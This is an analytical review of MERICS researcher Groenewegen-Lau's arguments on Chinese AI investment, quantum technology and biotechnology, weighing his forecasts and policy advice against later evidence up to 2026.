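The evidence supports a narrower claim than his. Beijing is keeping some foreign investors out and gaining influence over leading companies, but private Chinese investors still supply most of the money for AI models. State investors play a larger role in semiconductors. His remedy would also need Washington's help, since Beijing can't lift the American ban.

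### Listings and new companies

Investors can now get their money back more easily than when he wrote. In January 2026, two model developers (Zhipu and MiniMax) and two chip designers (Biren and Iluvatar CoreX) listed in Hong Kong within eight days, together raising $2.4 billion. Tng and George value listings and other exits by Chinese AI companies at $19.6 billion in 2025 and $25.9 billion in 2026 up to 12 April, compared with $75.1 billion in 2021. Hong Kong has partly replaced the American exchanges, whose loss he thought very damaging. But the median wait before an exit had grown to nearly ten years by 2025, from five or six in the late 2010s.

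His prediction about unicorns may be holding up better. Much of the money in 2026 went to companies that were already worth over a billion dollars before his article appeared. Investors valued Moonshot AI at 2.5 billion dollars in February 2024 and at 10 billion in January 2026. Early-stage investment in AI companies fell from 10.4 billion dollars in 2021 to 3.3 billion in 2025. Both facts are consistent with China producing fewer new unicorns while its existing ones grow. Confirming the prediction would require a count of new Chinese unicorns in 2025 and 2026, which KPMG's unicorn data don't provide because they are global and include later funding rounds for existing unicorns.

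### Has innovation suffered?

His view hasn't held up so far in AI models. In March 2025 R1 was sixth on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on blind votes by users, and four other Chinese models were in the top 20. In August 2026 Kynge's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* described China's models as catching up to their American rivals. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

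That gap is weak evidence for his argument, because US export controls also limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Some of these developers also have different goals, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities.

A comparison between chips and models seems at first to support him. The state has concentrated its money on chips, through a national fund that raised 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second and 340 billion in its third. The fund helped build China's leading makers of processors and memory chips, but Tsinghua Unigroup, another high-profile chipmaker, collapsed. In 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million H20 AI chips in China, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. Model developers received much less direct state support than chipmakers but came much closer to the frontier.

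But the comparison doesn't show that state money held the chipmakers back. Beijing spends so much on chips because China is behind in them and can't count on buying the best ones abroad. Chip factories also cost far more than software.

Like him, Chang and colleagues worry that Beijing's state-driven model "may hamper" sectors that private companies have traditionally led, but they cite his 2024 study for this, so it isn't independent support. They do add some evidence of their own. Experienced investors told them privately that state capital could slow innovation, and as much as 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was reportedly unused. *China’s AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), from the same series as his study, also raises the possibility that Beijing will struggle to reconcile state steering with market-led innovation.

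These are mostly forecasts, and twenty months is too short to test Groenewegen-Lau's. If a promising founder failed to raise money in 2025, the missing company might not be noticeable until the 2030s. DeepSeek may be an earlier test. Fortune (2026) reports that its managers have told investors they will put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialisation. The state fund, which now has a vote in the company, may have different priorities.

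Groenewegen-Lau has no known public position on AI safety, AI regulation or the risks of advanced AI.

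## What has he found on quantum technology and biotechnology, and what does he advise?

Groenewegen-Lau advises European governments to exclude Chinese partners from publicly funded quantum projects. But he sees more room for global collaboration in biotechnology than in some other critical technologies, because it benefits patients and Chinese companies need foreign partners.

### China's lead in quantum communication

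Ordinary computers store information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can represent combinations of both, which should let quantum computers solve some problems that ordinary computers can't, including breaking common forms of encryption. Quantum communication uses particles of light to send encryption keys. Anyone who intercepts a key disturbs it, which alerts the sender and receiver.

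Antonia Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau examined both technologies in *China's long view on quantum tech has the US and EU playing catch-up*, which MERICS published in December 2024. They used Chinese policy documents and data on papers, patents and investment, interviewed scientists, and held a roundtable with about 20 quantum researchers based in Europe. They left out quantum sensors, the branch closest to military use, because sensors mostly make existing measurements more precise. Some of the researchers called China's quantum programme a "black box", so the study may well have missed secret work.

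China is furthest ahead in quantum communication. In 2004 researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei sent an encryption key 125 kilometres from Beijing to Tianjin. They founded QuantumCTek in 2009 to sell the equipment. The state completed the first phase of a national network in 2020, and the network is now 12,000 kilometres long and includes two satellites. Signals on the ground pass through stations along the way, which makes them less secure, so satellites are better for long distances. In the West, the leading projects were a network around Geneva and a pilot between banks on the US East Coast.

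*Benchmarking Quantum Technology Performance*, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, also ranks China first in quantum communication, with a share of 34 percent to 17 percent for the United States. But China is ahead partly because Washington has shown much less interest in this branch and has hardly competed. The length of the network is also a poor measure of demand. QuantumCTek claimed more than 700,000 clients in 2023, but it had never made a profit when it listed in Shanghai in 2020, and investors were counting on government orders.

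Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau think quantum technology suits the whole-of-nation system better than the other technologies China wants to excel in. A handful of public institutes do the basic research with expensive equipment, and the first uses are in defence and security. Private investors matter much less than in the United States. Only 22 Chinese quantum companies had received venture capital since 2017, some with doubtful links to the field, and Alibaba and Baidu closed their quantum computing teams in 2023.

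They also suggest that China can "brute-force its way to quantum supremacy" with enough money, because the principles are public and most remaining problems are in engineering. Their own evidence makes this doubtful. The United States still leads in quantum computing, mainly through private companies such as IBM and Google, and a German scientist told them that the key breakthroughs tend not to come from China. They also write that nobody knows which type of quantum computer will succeed, so a government could spend heavily on the wrong one.

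It isn't clear how much Beijing is spending either. The study's summary puts it at about 15 billion dollars, while the main text cites a McKinsey estimate, printed as 150 billion, that the authors say they couldn't verify. They also repeat an estimate that China accounts for more than half of the world's public investment in quantum technology and spends four times as much as the United States. But if China spends 15 billion, the United States spends a quarter of that, and Europe has pledged 12 billion, as they report, China's share would be just under half, even before counting Japan or Canada.

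### Research ties and export controls

Six months before the study, Groenewegen-Lau made his recommendations in *Europe must end its quantum technology research with China*, published on 25 June 2024. He asked the EU and national governments to exclude Chinese partners from publicly funded projects, a narrower measure than the title suggests. He called this "a painful but necessary first step". His model was nuclear science, where Europeans work with Chinese partners only on a few projects in experimental physics.

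He also wanted all European countries to follow Spain, France and Britain in classing critical quantum components as dual-use, or usable by both civilians and the military. Exporters would then need a permit. Much of the equipment is too common for such a list, so he thought Europe should also be able to block sales to particular companies and institutes. The United States does this with its Entity List, and had added the major Chinese quantum organisations to it that May.

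The article relies mainly on the American blacklist and a NATO warning, and gives no example of a European project that helped the Chinese military. The later study makes the concern more concrete. Pan Jianwei, the physicist who leads much of China's quantum research, took his doctorate in Vienna and worked in Heidelberg before returning to China in 2008. Leading European institutions then set up joint projects with him. Europe also benefited, because researchers in Vienna helped develop Micius, the first quantum satellite. If the principles are already in published papers, as Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi say, excluding Chinese partners would mainly protect engineering know-how.

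Fewer than 10 percent of quantum papers from EU countries had a Chinese co-author in 2023, according to an earlier version of MERICS's web page *Quantum*. A ban on collaboration with Chinese researchers would therefore affect a fairly small part of European quantum research, though possibly some of its most expensive experiments.

At the roundtable, some researchers urged Europe to act, while others warned that non-specialists might impose rash restrictions that slow harmless work. Hmaidi and Groenewegen-Lau still regard quantum computing and communication as too sensitive to develop with authoritarian countries. But they call for science diplomacy and common standards, and are more cautious about how well export controls work.

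Their main example is the dilution refrigerator, which cools certain quantum computers almost to absolute zero. Finnish, British and American companies held 70 percent of the world market, so it looked like a good choke point. In 2022 Britain refused to license a sale to China by Oxford Instruments, and a Beijing institute bought three refrigerators from Finland's Bluefors instead. The United States issued its own controls only in September 2024, after five years of rumours. Finland still hadn't finalised its control list when the study appeared, although the authors found no evidence of sales in 2024.

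Meanwhile, QuantumCTek and a research centre in Anhui province had begun to make their own refrigerator. It provides 450 microwatts of cooling power at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. The British, Canadian and American controls apply above 600 microwatts, so the Chinese model doesn't yet replace the machines that those countries restrict. The centre was still developing a 1,000-microwatt version that would replace them.

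The Finnish sale shows that one country's refusal achieves little if another is willing to sell. It happened before the controls of 2023 and 2024, so it isn't evidence that they failed. The authors sensibly conclude from this one case that governments need technical expertise and agreement with their allies.

More broadly, they advise promoting European quantum companies as well as protecting them. Europe does well in basic research but has struggled to turn it into products. They want more investment in deployment and in growing companies, and fewer national rules that keep investors out. A company that gets its first funding in one European country should be able to list its shares in another. They also want Europe to monitor Chinese progress closely, because it might otherwise keep using encryption that China had already broken.

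### Quantum technology since 2024

The EU published a quantum strategy in July 2025. According to Pajot et al. (2026), it aims to make Europe one of the world leaders by 2030, alongside the United States and China. The Berlin think tank GPPi (2025) called the strategy encouraging but wanted more attention to security. The strategy fits the advice from MERICS, though Mario Draghi had also called for a stronger quantum industry in his report on European competitiveness.

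The current version of MERICS's *Quantum* reports that quantum investment in China reached 3.2 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. In June, *Quantum* also noted that Origin Quantum, China's leading maker of quantum computers, had raised nearly 3 billion yuan before a planned stock market listing, at a valuation of 21 billion. Large investors are evidently returning to the field, but MERICS doesn't break down how much of the money is private, so the 2024 finding that the state dominates may still hold.

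The 2024 study forecast that China would launch a third quantum satellite, in a higher orbit, by 2026. But Pan said in June 2025 that a high-orbit satellite would go up around 2027.

Groenewegen-Lau's proposals leave a gap for Chinese quantum investment in Europe. In October 2025 a Shanghai venture capital firm signed an agreement with Origin Quantum for a joint computing centre in Málaga, Spain. A privately funded centre would fall outside his proposed ban on Chinese partners in public projects. Spain is one of the countries whose export controls he had praised, but those controls wouldn't apply, because bringing a Chinese computer to Europe isn't an export to China. Europe would need to screen such investments separately.

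### Why Chinese companies license their drugs

In biotechnology, Chinese companies depend much more on foreigners. Groenewegen-Lau and Alexander Brown described this in *Lab leader, market ascender*, an April 2025 MERICS study. By 2022 China was producing three to four times as many highly cited biotechnology papers as Europe. But China accounted for only 4.8 percent of the world biotechnology market in 2024, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 31 percent for Europe.

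Chinese drug companies can get around their small home market by out-licensing, which means selling another company the right to develop or market a drug. The Chinese company discovers a promising drug and runs the early tests. A foreign company then pays a sum upfront and promises more if the drug does well. It also helps pay for the later trials, which are far more expensive, and deals with regulators abroad. In 2017, for example, Johnson & Johnson paid 350 million dollars to work with Legend Biotech on Carvykti, a treatment for bone marrow cancer. Carvykti's sales reached about 900 million dollars in 2024.

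Early trials are cheap and fast in China. In his testimony to the USCC, *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems*, Groenewegen-Lau (2025) put the cost of a first-phase trial at about a third of the US cost. Large public hospitals can find patients within weeks. He also told the commission that a trial can start within three months of the final plan, because an application is approved automatically if regulators raise no questions within 60 working days. But his study with Brown found that official approval often took about 25 weeks, compared with 12 in Germany. The two figures may cover different steps, but China's advantage is clearer in recruitment.

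Beijing also keeps drug prices low to control healthcare costs. Between 2019 and 2024, companies had to cut the prices of new drugs by an average of 50 to 65 percent to get them onto the public insurance list. These low prices discourage investors. Private funding for Chinese biotechnology fell to about 4.2 billion dollars in 2024, which was 28 percent of its 2021 peak. Chinese venture capital as a whole fell less steeply. An industry insider told the Chinese magazine Caixin that they wanted a market rather than subsidies.

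Western drug companies have reason to license Chinese drugs because patents on products worth 250 billion dollars will soon expire. In his testimony, Groenewegen-Lau valued licensing from China to the West at a record 41.5 billion dollars in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2023. Chinese companies may not receive the full amount, because such totals usually include payments that depend on a drug's success. The April study cites a separate estimate that upfront payments for drugs still in development came to just over 2.5 billion dollars up to November 2024.

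Most of these drugs improve on existing ones. Only 10.5 percent of the products that Chinese companies licensed out were first-in-class, meaning they work in a new way. Groenewegen-Lau described this as one part frontier science to four parts "fast follower", but his own figures give one part to more than eight. He expected the share of original drugs to grow and listed measures that would show this, such as the number of original drugs from China that reach US regulators each year.

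### His advice to Washington

He testified that depending too much on Chinese companies puts the United States at risk, but that cutting ties would slow drug development.

On the risks, he said that 79 percent of American companies had at least one programme whose cell banks or genetic material were stored in China, and would need two to eight years to replace that capacity. He dated the survey to October 2024, but the article in his footnote is from May. In the April study, 79 percent is the share of 124 American biotechnology companies that worked with Chinese contract manufacturers. Either version shows heavy dependence, but a company can use a Chinese manufacturer without storing its cell banks or genetic material in China.

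He also feared that American companies would lose skills as Chinese partners took over trials and production, and that Beijing could stop exports of medicines or put civilian research to military use. His worst case was the deliberate or accidental release of a novel pathogen, though he did not estimate how likely this was. He argued that the loss of American expertise could make it harder to establish the cause and respond. He suggested that dialogue with China might be needed, as with nuclear weapons, to keep misunderstandings from escalating.

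On the other side, he cited an estimate that replacing Chinese production would cost American drug makers a one-time 18 billion dollars, plus an extra 12 billion a year in labour. With less money, companies would drop some early research. This part of the argument is convincing, but he is less convincing when he calls Chinese licensing, research and manufacturing major drivers of the rise in new American drug approvals, which averaged 47 a year from 2015 to 2024. He offers no evidence that they caused the rise, and he says himself that Chinese biotechnology began to produce significant results only after 2016.

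Most of his recommendations would reduce American dependence without banning Chinese suppliers:

- tax credits for factories that make biological drugs, and a guaranteed minimum capacity at home for antibiotics and some other products
- a five-year rolling stock of drug ingredients for which China supplies more than half of US imports
- a twice-yearly list of risky dependencies, a possible duty to map the supply chain of every licensed drug, and drills every two years for a complete halt in Chinese exports
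- research awards for new antibiotics and pandemic countermeasures, and easier visas for scientists
- loan guarantees for new contract manufacturers, shared with the EU, Canada and Australia

He told the commission that "none of these steps aim to sever science links", but another of his proposals could do so. He wanted to bar federal contracts with companies subject to China's rules on human genetic material, which restrict sending samples abroad. Western companies that run trials in China may have to follow those rules too, so the ban could force them to choose between those trials and US federal contracts.

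His tone had also changed since April, when he and Brown, writing for Europeans, concluded that it was broadly in Europe's interest to keep benefiting from Chinese biotechnology while reducing its own vulnerabilities. At the hearing six weeks later, he spent much more time on coercion and military risk, partly because the hearing was about threats to American security.

Even so, his advice was milder than that of another body advising Congress, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. In April 2025 it had called for a strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down", according to BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns*. It also wanted to stop companies that work with US security and health agencies from using certain Chinese suppliers, according to Axios' *China is beating U.S. in biotech advances, report warns* (2025).

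Congress moved in that direction in December 2025, when it passed the BIOSECURE Act, which limits the role of Chinese companies in American biotechnology research. The USCC's November report included a proposal for a federal laboratory to set standards for biological measurement, according to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). The proposal may not have come from Groenewegen-Lau, since he had suggested that the same federal agency do a different task, writing security standards for drug manufacturers, and the commission had heard from 50 experts.

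### AstraZeneca

In January 2026 the British drug company AstraZeneca announced it would invest 15 billion dollars in research and production in China by 2030. In *AstraZeneca’s R&D bet makes China a pharma innovation hub*, a MERICS paper published that March, Groenewegen-Lau took this as evidence that American and European policies "are not (yet) having the intended impact". AstraZeneca planned to employ 20,000 people in China, more than in the United States or Britain, although China provided only about 12 percent of its sales. It had also signed a deal worth up to 18.5 billion dollars with the Chinese company CSPC, after smaller ones in 2024 and 2025.

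He was right that AstraZeneca was willing to risk annoying Western governments. Semafor's *AstraZeneca deepens China investment* (2026) notes that Beijing detained the company's top executive in China in 2024, and even that didn't deter it. He also wrote that AstraZeneca was investing much less in its other research hubs, but according to Caixin Global's *AstraZeneca Doubles Down on China With 100 Billion Yuan Pledge* (2026), it had promised to invest 50 billion dollars in the United States by 2030, more than three times its pledge to China. The American sum may not all be for research, but the Chinese sum isn't either.

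It was also too early to judge the new policies. The BIOSECURE Act was about three months old, and the European Biotech Act was only a draft. He had told the USCC that companies need at least two years to replace Chinese manufacturers. If so, the BIOSECURE Act could hardly have had much effect by March.

### State laboratories and foreign buyers

The two fields differ most in who pays once the basic research is done. In quantum technology, the Chinese state funds the laboratories, owns much of the industry and buys many of the products. Foreign governments can withhold equipment and expertise, but China doesn't need foreign customers. In biotechnology, the state pays for much of the early research but keeps drug prices too low for companies to recover the cost of the most advanced treatments in China. Western governments could therefore do far more damage to biotechnology than to quantum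 technology by closing their markets, but their own patients and drug companies would suffer too.

This makes his different advice on the two fields reasonable, but biotechnology is too varied for a single rule. DNA sequencing has more in common with quantum technology. The Chinese company BGI runs the national gene bank and bought its first large set of sequencing machines with a state bank loan. Its subsidiary MGI had 47 percent of the Chinese market for such machines in 2024, while the share of its American rival Illumina fell from 59 percent in 2020 to 26.5 percent in 2024. In 2025, Beijing banned Illumina from exporting sequencers to China. MGI has had little success in Europe and the United States, but it can grow at home in a way that a Chinese cancer drug company can't. Two Danish universities ended their cooperation with BGI in 2024, after Denmark's intelligence services warned about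 military and surveillance uses.
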